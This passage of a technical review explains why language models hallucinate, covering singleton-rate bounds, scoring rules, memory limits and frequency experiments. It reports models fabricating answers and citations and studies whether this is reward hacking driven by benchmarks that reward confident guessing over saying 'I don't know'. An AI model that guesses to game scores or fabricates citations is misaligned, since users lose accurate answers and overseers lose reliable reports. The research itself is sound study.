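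The argument requires only that the model can represent such a simple change and that training finds it. A small gap is also a weaker condition than the calibration Kalai and Vempala assumed, because it concerns a single threshold. An auditor could estimate the gap by checking how often the model assigns training examples and generated outputs probabilities above the threshold. This is feasible for birthdays, but for open-ended text nobody knows how many plausible falsehoods there are, so the threshold is unknown.

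### Prompts, abstentions and facts seen once

Arbitrary facts are a case where classification is provably hard. In Theorem 3, each question has one right answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. The source replies either with that answer or with "I don't know". The singleton rate is now the number of questions that exactly one training example answers, divided by the number of training examples, N. With probability at least 99 percent,

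error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − gap

The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* proves this by treating the answer to an unseen question as chosen at random after training, since the training data contain no information about it. If the classifier accepts 30 percent of the dates for a person, it has a 70 percent chance of rejecting the right date and accepts, on average, 30 percent of the wrong ones. These two figures add up to 100 percent whatever share of dates the classifier accepts. Each counts for half, so the expected classification error on unseen questions is always 50 percent. Theorem 1 doubles this, which makes the generation error rate roughly the missing mass, which the singleton rate estimates.

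For birthdays with a singleton rate of 0.20 and a gap of 0.01, the lower bound on the error rate is about 7 percent with a million training examples and 17 percent with 100 million. Kalai and Vempala's bound needs less data to become informative, but it doesn't cover questions or abstentions. Like theirs, the new bound can't be raised much, because a similar memorizing algorithm that also abstains as often as the source does has no gap and an error rate of at most about 20 percent with 100 million examples.

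Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training data helps but does not stop the fabrications, because the people who wrote those examples lacked different facts from the ones the model lacks. If the source answers each question 90 percent of the time, a model without a gap abstains on unseen questions only about 10 percent of the time.

The theorem still assumes that users ask questions in the same proportions as they appear in the training data. Kalai and colleagues call this unrealistic and say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails, although users who mostly ask about famous people would see fewer errors.

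### Errors that come from a poor model

Classification can also be hard because the model is badly suited to the task. Let opt be the lowest classification error that any model of a given type can achieve, using any threshold. Every model of that type then has an error rate of at least 2 × opt, minus the same two terms as before. For multiple-choice questions with C options, one right answer and no option to abstain, the bound no longer involves the gap:

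error rate ≥ 2(1 − 1/C) × opt

The trigram model that cannot distinguish "She lost it" from "He lost it" has an opt of 1/2. With two options, the formula gives an error rate of at least 1/2, which matches the direct calculation.

Kalai and colleagues also asked several models how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, and other models gave answers as high as 7. These models receive text as tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that reasons step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly. Assuming the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, the wrong answers came from a weakness in the model rather than missing facts. A better model can remove errors of this kind, but it cannot work out a birthday missing from its training data.

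### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

The theorem applies to pretrained models, and post-training can deliberately widen the gap. Presenting the work of Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, Vempala said that developers could in principle reduce hallucinations to zero this way. In the second half of their argument, Kalai and colleagues try to explain why developers haven't done so.

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Under that rule, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". On average, a model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays will get 2.7 right and 997 wrong, and will outscore a model that abstains on all of them.

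Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, uses language models to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not help the user, which might include "I don't know", should score 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains hallucinations should score 5 or 6.

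The remedy is to penalize errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has probability w of being right, answering has an expected score of w − L(1 − w). It should therefore answer when

w > L/(1 + L)

A tester who wants a threshold of t should set the penalty at t/(1 − t) points, so thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent require penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty for 75 percent as 2.) A penalty of zero gives the usual scoring, under which it is always better to guess than to abstain.

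This is Chow's rule expressed in different units. Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric, so that one model can adjust how often it abstains to suit each penalty. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often does best when the penalty is high and one that rarely abstains does best when it is low, so no single model is best overall unless it is always right.

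They also repeated OpenAI's comparison of two models on SimpleQA, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction that errors carried no penalty:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not stated | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no penalty stated | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
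| GPT-5-mini, no penalty stated | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini only when GPT-5-mini had not been told that guessing carried no penalty. The figures also indicate that GPT-5-mini had mostly declined questions it would have gotten wrong. Without the instruction, it was right on 43 percent of the questions it answered. With the instruction, it answered nearly all the questions. The share it answered rose by 61.7 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only 5.8 points, so it got roughly 9 percent of the additional questions right.

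### Whether a transformer can abstain

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the whole account. They argue that fabrication is built into the transformer, which continues patterns in text and has no access to the world. Their case has three main steps:

- A transformer always has to produce a next token, so guessing is the only thing it can do.
- A low probability shows that a pattern was rare in the training text, which is different from the model registering that it lacks a fact.
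- Rewards for abstaining can therefore teach a model to write "I don't know" in contexts that resemble its training examples, but not to recognize when it should.

The first step fails because "I don't know" is itself a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept in the third step that a model can learn to write it, so the remaining question is whether the model can write it at the right times.

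The second step is stronger, because a probability doesn't guarantee truth and a model may be confident about a popular falsehood. But a model doesn't need to know the right date to decline a question about a birthday it hasn't seen. It only needs some internal difference, which can be entirely statistical, between questions it has learned to answer and questions it hasn't. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA suggest that such a difference exists and that the model can act on it.

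The experiments used a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each answer against a structured database and forces the model to abstain if the answer fails. On questions about American rivers and about philosophers, no false answer got through. The paper also reports that without the oracle, the transformer kept giving false answers even after prompting or fine-tuning had made abstention available. These results show that a checker with the facts can block errors on the questions its database covers, but they do not establish the architectural argument's conclusion that every method of training must fail.

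He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a single small transformer to answer or abstain depending on a target accuracy given in the prompt. Across eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10 to 90 percent increased the model's abstentions from about 19 to 49 percent. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent, still well short of the 90 percent target.

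An earlier attempt with the same penalties had failed, with the model abstaining equally often at every target. He and colleagues trace this to the training algorithm, which samples several replies to a question, subtracts their average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half the replies are wrong and half are abstentions, every wrong reply scores −1, whether the penalty was 1 point or 9. The division therefore removed most of the effect of the penalty's size. He and colleagues dropped it and scaled down the rewards at high targets to keep training stable. The earlier failure shows that announcing a penalty is not enough, but it doesn't show that a transformer cannot learn to abstain.

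*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that hallucinations on contest mathematics fell as the confidence required to answer rose, reaching zero at a threshold of 100 percent. The zero is weak evidence by itself, because a model that declines every question also produces no hallucinations.

### Whether incentives explain the fabrications that remain

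Evidence that a model can respond to a penalty does not show that accuracy scores caused its fabrications. In OpenAI's companion article, Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Under the proposed explanation, evaluations contribute indirectly because developers choose data, algorithms and finished models partly by their benchmark scores. Guessing provably maximizes accuracy scores, but the proof does not establish how much this affects the models that companies release.

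Benchmarks may not be the only source of the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Post-training on their preferences can reward a plausible fabrication more than an admission of ignorance. If so, new benchmark rules would leave part of the problem in place.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tried to separate two possible causes of fabricated citations, training incentives and lack of knowledge. The study tested twelve versions of open models, from different stages of training, on 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some questions called for well-known works, others for obscure but real ones, and the rest had no correct citation. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent in the base models to 56.7 percent after post-training. Asking for citations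 also increased fabrication by 47.8 percentage points more in post-trained models than in base models.

These results fit the incentive account, but they fit others too. A model trained to follow instructions will supply citations when someone asks for them, and the more it supplies, the more chances it has to invent one. Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but this pattern did not appear in the original twelve models or after three more were added. The first test had only a 73 percent chance of detecting the predicted effect, so the null result is not decisive. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that testing for it properly would require changing the reward during training.

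Another objection is that companies may not act on the mathematics, even if it is correct. An essay published by ScienceAlert asks what would happen to the user experience if ChatGPT said "I don't know" to 30 percent of queries. This is a serious commercial concern that could explain why fabrication persists, but it doesn't show that fabrication is inevitable. Open rubrics partly address this concern, because a user who wants a best guess can ask for one. However, Kalai and colleagues admit that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so developers still have to choose how cautious the model should be by default.

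### Which models the theorem applies to

The researchers have described their result in different ways. OpenAI's article denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain. In Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, Vempala says that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are consistent if Vempala's applies only while a model remains calibrated. A pretrained model with a small calibration gap will fabricate some of the facts it has not learned, but post-training can undo that calibration. The *Nature* article says that finished models should be poorly calibrated in this sense.

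The theorem supports the rate claim for pretrained models with a small gap, and the support is strongest for arbitrary facts. It supports the every-input claim only for those models, since a positive error rate implies at least one error. It doesn't support the confidence claim, because it is consistent with a model that answers 80 percent of questions, declines the rest and never fabricates. Such a model would have to identify the 20 percent it has not learned, and the theorem doesn't show how well a neural network can do this.

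## Finite memory and confident false positives, from Bloom filters to 2026

A model that answers the questions it has learned and declines the rest needs memory to tell the two apart. Decades earlier, computer scientists had worked out how much memory this takes in a simpler setting, where a program stores a list so compactly that it can check whether an item is on the list but cannot read the list back.

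### Filters that never miss a member

Burton Bloom published such a method in 1970. Suppose a website refuses any password on a list of a million leaked ones. A Bloom filter starts as a long row of bits, all set to 0. For each leaked password, ten fixed formulas turn it into ten scattered positions in the row, and the program sets those bits to 1. To test a new password, the program checks the ten positions the formulas give for it. If any of those bits is 0, the password is certainly not on the list. If all ten are 1, the program treats it as leaked.

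The website's filter flags every leaked password. It wrongly flags a password that was not leaked only if leaked passwords happen to have set all ten of that password's bits. When half the bits in the row are 1, the chance of this is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Keeping the other half at 0 takes about 14.4 bits per leaked password, however long the passwords are.

Carter and four co-authors proved in 1978 how little memory such a filter can use, according to Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*. If the filter accepts a share ε of non-members and the list is a tiny part of all possible items, then

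bits per member ≥ log₂(1/ε)

This follows from a counting argument. Each setting of the filter's memory accepts about a share ε of all possible items. Since the filter never misses a member, a setting works only for lists whose items it accepts in full. It accepts every item in a random list of n items with probability of about εⁿ, so the filter needs at least (1/ε)ⁿ settings to cover every list, which takes n·log₂(1/ε) bits. With 10 bits per member, any filter must accept at least about 1 in 1,024 non-members. Bloom's design uses 44 percent more memory than the minimum for a given ε.

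### Facts as a list to recognize

Guo and Li treat a language model as a filter for facts. They imagine a vast collection of plausible claims, of which a small random subset is true and the rest count as false. The training data contains every true claim, so there is no missing mass, and unseen facts cannot explain any error. The model gives each claim a score from 0 to 1, its estimate of the probability that the claim is true. Its memory budget is the information, in bits, that its weights hold about which claims are true.

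As facts become very rare among claims, the smallest budget that keeps errors within given limits is

bits per fact = KL(scores on facts ‖ scores on non-facts)

for whichever pair of score distributions meets the limits with the smallest divergence. This is the KL divergence from earlier, measured in bits and applied to scores instead of texts.

The formula can be explained by a search through a huge set of random tables, each of which gives every claim a score drawn from the non-fact distribution. The search is for a table in which the n facts happen to have the scores intended for facts. A random table qualifies with probability about 2^(−n·KL), so finding one takes about 2^(n·KL) tables, and recording which table it was takes n·KL bits. Guo and Li prove that no other scheme can use fewer bits. If every fact must score 1, the formula reduces to the bound from 1978.

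A model that recognizes every fact using 10 bits of memory per fact accepts about 1 non-fact in 1,024. Lowering that rate to one in a million takes about 20 bits per fact, since each extra bit halves it.

A false positive rate of 1 in 1,024 can still produce many errors when a model compares many possible answers. For a stranger, the model should accept no birthday. If it accepts each of 365 dates independently with probability 1/1,024, it will accept at least one date for about 30 percent of strangers. At 20 bits per fact, the share falls to about 1 in 2,900.

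### Why the false claims score as high as the facts

Under log loss, a score of x costs −ln x on a fact and −ln(1 − x) on a non-fact. It would be natural to expect a model short of memory to give doubtful claims middling scores. Guo and Li prove that the best use of a fixed budget is different, and that it is unique. Every fact gets the same score, x*. A share q of the non-facts also gets x*, and all other non-facts get 0, where

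q = 2^(−bits per fact)

The model has enough memory to rule out most false claims, but a share q of them rema​in along with all the facts. It has no memory left to distinguish these false claims from the facts, so it cannot score them lower. Varying the scores at random within this group would only increase the loss. Any threshold that accepts the facts therefore also accepts these false claims.

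This makes the scores equal, but not necessarily high. With 10 bits per fact, if facts and non-facts carry equal weight in training, the best value of x* is 1/(1 + q), or 99.9 percent. If training weights the two groups by how many claims each contains, and only one claim in a billion is a fact, the best x* is about one in a million. That model would have almost no confidence in any claim, including the facts, and a sensible threshold would make it decline every question. The prediction of confident errors therefore depends on training that rewards the model for recognizing facts, which is a fair assumption for a product that people expect to answer their questions.

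### What a model gains by giving up some facts

A designer can also settle for recognizing only some of the facts. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, put this trade-off into a convenient form. Let R be the number of bits per fact that the model's scores carry, α the share of facts it accepts, and h(α) the entropy, in bits, of an event with probability α. Their Theorem 3.3, converted here from natural units to bits, states that when facts are very rare,

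share of non-facts accepted ≥ 2^(−(R + h(α))/α)

For R = 10, this gives:

| Facts accepted | Smallest possible share of non-facts accepted |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,024 |
| 90% | about 1 in 3,200 |
| 75% | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 4.2 million |

Giving up half the facts can thus reduce false positives about 4,000-fold. Adjusting a model that has reached the log-loss optimum cannot achieve this reduction, because its facts and false positives have identical scores. Randomly declining half of the items with that score only halves the false positive rate, to 1 in 2,048. The larger reduction requires training the model to use its memory for fewer facts.

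Guo and Li conclude that a model with limited memory cannot eliminate false positives without rejecting everything. This holds in the limit as the number of possible claims grows to infinity. When the number is finite, a finite amount of memory is enough to store the true claims exactly. In one of their experiments, the claims are random 15-letter strings, of which 15,145 are true, and storing these exactly takes about 58 bits per true string. A model with 10 bits per true string could store about one in six of them exactly, decline all other strings, and never accept a false one.

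Birthdays take even less memory. If the model already has the list of people, it needs only log₂ 365, or about 8.5 bits, to store each date exactly. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) analyses questions like this, where each item has one of a fixed number of answers. With only half of the 8.5 bits per person, a model that must answer every question gives the wrong date for at least 39 percent of the people whose birthdays it has seen. A model that may decline to answer could use the same memory to store half the birthdays exactly and decline to give the others.

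To do that, it must recognize the people whose birthdays it has stored. The main theorem from Wang and colleagues doesn't count the memory needed for this list, but they also give a version that does. For one million known people out of eight billion, an exact list takes about 14.4 bits per person, more than the birthdays themselves. A filter with 10 bits per person takes less memory, but it wrongly identifies 1 in 1,024 people outside the list as being on it. The model would then give each of those people a birthday with the same confidence as any other.

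This theorem comes closest to the confidence claim because its model is given every fact and can decline to answer. The errors are unavoidable only if the facts follow no pattern, the model must recognize most of them, and its memory is too small to store them exactly.

### Tests on small and fine-tuned models

Guo and Li tested the prediction by training two-layer transformers, small enough to run out of memory, to recognize the 15,145 random strings. The models had 8,767, 15,145 or 33,085 parameters. Each training step used all the true strings and an equal number of fresh false ones. Most false strings scored near 0, but some scored as high as the true ones, as the theorem predicts. The overlap was clearest when the true strings' scores were tightly concentrated. When training gave the true strings little weight, the scores of both groups spread out, which the theorem does not predict.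 Giving the true strings more weight improved recall but sharply increased false positives.

The KL divergence between the two sets of scores was about 12 percent above the theoretical minimum for the same errors. The models therefore used the information in their scores almost as efficiently as possible, but they still made confident mistakes.

For a more realistic test, Guo and Li fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with two billion parameters. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They trained this adapter to recognize 10,000 items, either random 13-digit numbers or real ISBNs (book identifiers). In twelve runs, the divergence was 14 to 22 percent above the minimum. Pretraining sped up learning but did not noticeably improve the final trade-off, even for ISBNs, which have some regular structure. One ISBN run achieved about 3.4 bits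 per book. At full recall, even a perfect filter with that budget would accept about 9 percent of the false ISBNs.

The experiments are good evidence for the predicted shape of the errors, but weaker evidence that a lack of capacity caused them. The adapters stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits per trainable parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter on another Qwen model, and describes its capacity estimates as lower bounds. The tasks differ, but Guo and Li's adapters could probably have stored much more than they did.

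### Rules and facts in the same memory

Random facts also have to share a model's weights with grammar, reasoning and everything else it learns. Guo and Li argue that training favours such regularities, because they reduce the loss on many examples at once. Xu and colleagues turned this competition into a bound. They split the information a model retains from its training data into general rules, basic facts that no rule implies, and a record of which examples happened to be in the training set. Let C be the total budget in bits, and let C_rule and C_gen be the least that the rules and the record take up. If the model recognizes all n basic facts, and these are rare among the candidates, then

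share of false basic claims accepted ≥ 2^(−(C − C_rule − C_gen)/n)

Suppose a model has 11 million bits of memory and one million basic facts to store. If its rules take one million bits and the record takes almost none, about 10 bits remain per fact, and the model accepts at least 1 in 1,024 false claims. If the rules took three million bits, about 8 bits would remain per fact, and the rate would be at least 1 in 256. But rules also save memory, because the model can work out the facts they imply instead of storing them.

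Xu and colleagues also trained transformers with 0.66 to 18.4 million parameters on a network of artificial relationships in which some facts imply others. In their family analogy, if Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, then Carol is Alice's grandmother. The training data included every basic fact and some of the implied ones. To measure errors, the researchers took the lowest probability that a model gave to any true fact and counted the false basic claims that scored at least as high.

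Models generally accepted more false claims when the data followed 6,400 rules than when it followed 16 or 256, with the same numbers of basic and implied examples. Small and medium-sized models usually needed an intermediate proportion of implied facts in training to keep false positives low. Larger models were less sensitive to the mixture, and with enough capacity the false positives fell to zero, so these errors can be eliminated in a finite world.

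The results fit the idea of a shared budget, but they do not rule out other explanations. Data with more rules may be harder to learn in the available training time. The error measure is also harsh, because one badly learned fact lowers the threshold for all the others. Xu and colleagues describe the evidence as qualitative and did not measure how much information went to rules and how much to facts.

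### Whether current models are short of space

How much these bounds matter in practice depends on how much a model can store. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on artificial facts and measured a capacity of about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with 8-bit parameters. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can hold 14 billion bits, more than they estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random data and measured about 3.6 bits per parameter. Their models memorized until they reached capacity and only then began to generalize.

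These capacity estimates may be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, note that Allen-Zhu and Li's figure of 2 bits required 1,000 exposures to each fact, and that 100 exposures gave only 1 bit. They allowed up to 40,000 exposures and searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize a set of facts perfectly. From 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. However, each entity also has its own learned vector, and larger sets of facts involved more entities, so the total number of parameters grew much faster than the width. The result therefore does not show that a fixed number of weights can hold exponentially many facts.

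Even at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could hold 3.2 trillion bits, or 320 bits for each of ten billion facts. Storing the random strings exactly took only 58 bits each. For a model of that size, the bound matters only if training leaves most of the capacity unused or fills it with something else.

Model size still seems to limit the recall of rare facts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested models on 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Across 93 open-weight models, the largest with 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although their reasoning had improved.

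*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) extrapolates from a similar pattern to estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a rarely covered topic. At 2 bits each, these parameters could hold 100 trillion bits, vastly more than the topic can contain, so a shortage of total space cannot explain why so many would be needed. Smaller models probably have the space, but training does not use it for such a rare topic. Both studies compare existing models that also differ in training data, so neither can establish that size itself made the difference.

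Models seem to have less trouble storing better-known facts than recalling them. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the text that precedes it in the article. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts. But without step-by-step reasoning, such models failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them when asked in other ways. With reasoning, the failures fell to 11 or 12 percent.

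The gap was largest for facts from rarely visited pages. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 94.5 percent of these facts but could directly recall only 63 percent of those it had stored. Guo and Li's theorem does not explain such failures, because the information is already in the weights. However, Wikipedia is a favourable case, and many of Li's questions concern more obscure facts. Current large models are probably far from full, but they may still use little memory for facts that training rarely reinforces.

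### Looking facts up

A model with access to a database does not have to hold the facts in its weights, so the bound on its memory no longer limits its accuracy. Guo and Li give this as the reason retrieval reduces hallucination. At 58 bits each, ten billion facts would take about 73 gigabytes of storage outside the model, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

*T1* (2025) proves that a model judging whether a + b = c needs to retain no information about its training examples if it can use a tool to check. That tool can compute every answer, but a database of birthdays can only return what someone has entered, so missing and incorrect records become the new source of error. In *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024), models on one language task called an imperfect tool correctly every time, and all the remaining errors came from the tool.

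A search can also return the wrong record, such as one for another person with the same name. Even when the search returns the right record, the model may overlook it. Wang and colleagues compare a long prompt to a limited working memory in which facts compete for the model's attention. They cite tests in which models found relevant passages less reliably as the text grew longer.

The model may also fail to search at all. If it looks up only the people it does not recognize, it never checks the 1 stranger in 1,024 whom it mistakes for someone it knows, so the false positives of its own memory remain. Databases that use Bloom filters do the opposite, skipping the search when the filter rejects an item and checking the full records when it accepts one, so a false positive causes only a wasted search. A language model could get the same protection by looking up the facts it is about to state,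 including those it scores as nearly certain.

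## Experiments that vary how often a fact is seen, 2022 to 2026

If models fabricate because facts are missing from their training data, changing how often a fact appears there should change how reliably a model states it. Researchers have looked for this effect by counting mentions in real training data and by building artificial training sets in which they control how often each fact appears.

### Counting documents in real training data

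Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched quiz questions to documents in the training data of several open models. For example, for a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25 percent of questions correctly when about ten documents matched the question and more than 55 percent when 10,000 did. The counts are rough, because only a third of 300 matched documents checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question. Ten matches may therefore mean three or four statements of the fact.

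People who could read the relevant text did best on questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents matched to a sample of questions, which removed about 30 percent of the data. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many matched documents. It changed little on questions that had few, which both models answered badly.

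The retraining is good evidence that frequency affects accuracy, but it does not test the rate claim. Kandpal and colleagues counted right answers to direct questions, whereas the theorem concerns false statements in unprompted text. Most questions in their main quiz were also about facts with 100 to 100,000 matching documents, while the singleton rate counts only facts that appear once. BLOOM failed on three-quarters of the questions with about ten matching documents, probably mostly because it did not retain facts it had seen. Such failures would be in addition to any error the theorem predicts.

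*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a less uniform pattern in newer models. It tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on 600 subjects, grouped by the number of statements about them in the database Wikidata, and the effect of popularity depended on the model. The wording of the training text also matters. *AFCS* (2026) trained models further on text generated from individual facts. Compared with the same amount of training on a different rewriting of the same articles, this raised accuracy on the least popular subjects by about 6 percentage points in a 7-billion-parameter model and nearly 8 points in a 32-billion-parameter one. The two methods did about equally well on the most popular subjects.

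### Training sets with a chosen singleton rate

Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on the fabrication rate is the singleton rate minus miscalibration and some allowances for sampling and lucky guesses. If trained models repeatedly fell below this bound, one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false for them, and the theorem would be a poor guide to practice. If the fabrication rate did not change with the singleton rate at all, that would be weaker counter-evidence, suggesting that other causes matter far more.

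In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns looked for this response in bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, and the film's director, genre and year. They copied each fact a random number of times, copying a few very many times, and drew 10,000 training examples from the result. Changing the distribution of copies changed the singleton rate. Each trained model generated 10,000 statements. As the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

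A fabrication rate of 50 percent is far below a singleton rate of 100 percent, but it need not be below the theorem's floor, which falls as miscalibration rises. With 10,000 examples, the allowance for sampling is about 6 percentage points at 99 percent confidence, so the theorem requires a miscalibration of at least about 0.44, ignoring lucky guesses. A value that high is plausible because, when nearly every training fact is a singleton, the source almost always produces facts outside the sample, while a model that is right half the time is probably repeating its training facts. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, but they treated the inequality as a guide "rather than strictly checking" it. Their experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect but not the size of the floor.

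The rise may also have a second cause. With the sample size fixed, more singletons generally mean more distinct facts, which give a bigram model more chances to combine parts of different facts. If a director made both a comedy and a thriller, the model may attach the wrong genre to either film even though both were in its training data. Miao and Kearns report that models with a longer context fabricated less, as expected under this explanation, but the relationship with the singleton rate remained.

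They next fine-tuned four small transformers, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on synthetic biographies with seven attributes each. The training sets had 10,000 examples and singleton rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. The models again fabricated less when the singleton rate was lower.

To induce miscalibration, researchers repeated 5 percent of the training examples ten times during the last third of training. In the smallest T5 model, with a singleton rate of about 28 percent, fabrication fell by roughly 40 percent, and accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. But late repetition raised fabrication in both GPT-2 models, where fabrication fell only when the repetition came early in training, by 8 to 10 percent. Repetition at both stages did not reduce fabrication in any of the four models. All these results are consistent with the theorem, which sets a lower bound on fabrication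 but does not determine whether a particular change will reduce it.

The repetition may also reduce breadth. Five percent of 10,000 examples is 500 biographies, and if each appears ten times, they make up about a third of the training examples at that stage. A model can fabricate less by generating those 500 more often. Miao and Kearns warn of this risk and suggest that repeating the singletons themselves might work better than repeating randomly selected biographies.

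### Miscalibration that raises fabrication

Differentially private training protects personal data by limiting how much any single example can affect a model, partly by adding random noise. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects fabrication by repeating the bigram experiment with invented facts about people, foods and places. Of 25,000 possible statements, 2,000 were true. Each model trained on 200 examples and generated 3,000 statements. Repeating some of the training facts lowered fabrication modestly and unevenly. Adding noise to the model's counts increased fabrication, and more noise increased it further.

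This is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration lowers the floor on the fabrication rate but does not necessarily lower the rate itself. Suppose the singleton rate is 20 percent, and one model generates unseen statements 5 percent of the time while another does so 35 percent of the time. If both are otherwise calibrated, each has a miscalibration of about 0.15 and therefore a floor of about 5 percent. The first model is at its floor, and the second is 30 points above it. Repeating examples moves probability towards facts in the sample, while indiscriminate noise spreads it over combinations that are mostly false.

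The invented world is too small to test the theorem's lower bound on the fabrication rate. It has about 0.087 facts for every falsehood, so at 95 percent confidence the theorem's allowance for lucky guesses is 3 × 0.087/0.05, or about 5.2. The theorem subtracts this allowance from the singleton rate, which cannot exceed 1, so the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

Private training also increased fabrication in a larger model. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, including 124 recent ones about AI. They then asked the model to write those 124 articles and used an automatic checker to measure the share of claims that were supported. The share was 37.7 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 percent with moderate privacy, and 31.6 percent with a stricter setting, compared with 32.9 percent before fine-tuning. Human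 raters also found more unsupported claims under private training, though they often disagreed with the automatic checker.

A model can fail to learn a fact that appears many times in its training data, which makes it harder to say when a fact counts as "seen". Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on fictional facts that appeared between 1 and 60 times in each of 15 passes through the data. Without the noise added for privacy, the pretrained model learned even the facts that appeared once per pass. Under the strictest privacy settings it learned none, including those that appeared 900 times in total. The exact thresholds are uncertain because there were only five facts at each frequency. A fact that the model fails to retain has the same effect as one missing from the data, but the singleton rate does not count it.

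### Singletons and scientific discovery

Uzunoglu and colleagues varied the singleton rate in scientific data, where some unseen statements are plausible enough to be worth guessing. They fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose a material with given properties. The training sets of 10,000 materials came from the November 2024 version of a database, and the test materials first appeared in the September 2025 version. They counted a training example as a singleton if no other material in the set combined the same chemical elements. They also trained the models to propose single edits to DNA sequences that would produce a given pattern of gene activity.

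The models found more of the correct materials and edits as the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 points. In tests of gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the 2024 version, fabrication also rose with the singleton rate. Training for three or five passes instead of one increased calibration error at high singleton rates, and the rise in discoveries disappeared. This result fits the theory, in which miscalibration weakens the link between singletons and new statements.

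Uzunoglu and colleagues also separated the effects of singletons and variety, which the film experiment confounds. They fixed the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of element combinations at 5,000, and discoveries still increased as they raised the singleton rate from 0 to 40 percent. They report this control only for discoveries, so it does not show how much of the fabrication in the bigram models came from variety.

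The study is weaker as a test of the original floor. The researchers chose examples to reach each singleton rate, so unlike in a random sample, the rate doesn't estimate how often the source produces something new. Training on one-off examples may simply make a model more likely to propose unfamiliar combinations. The scoring also gives no credit for a suitable material that differs from the recorded one.

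### Whether pretrained models are calibrated about facts

The floor is high only if miscalibration is low, and a model can predict words well without being calibrated about facts. In the GPT-J experiment, private training often gave lower perplexity on the science articles, meaning the model predicted words better on average, even though the text it generated was less accurate.

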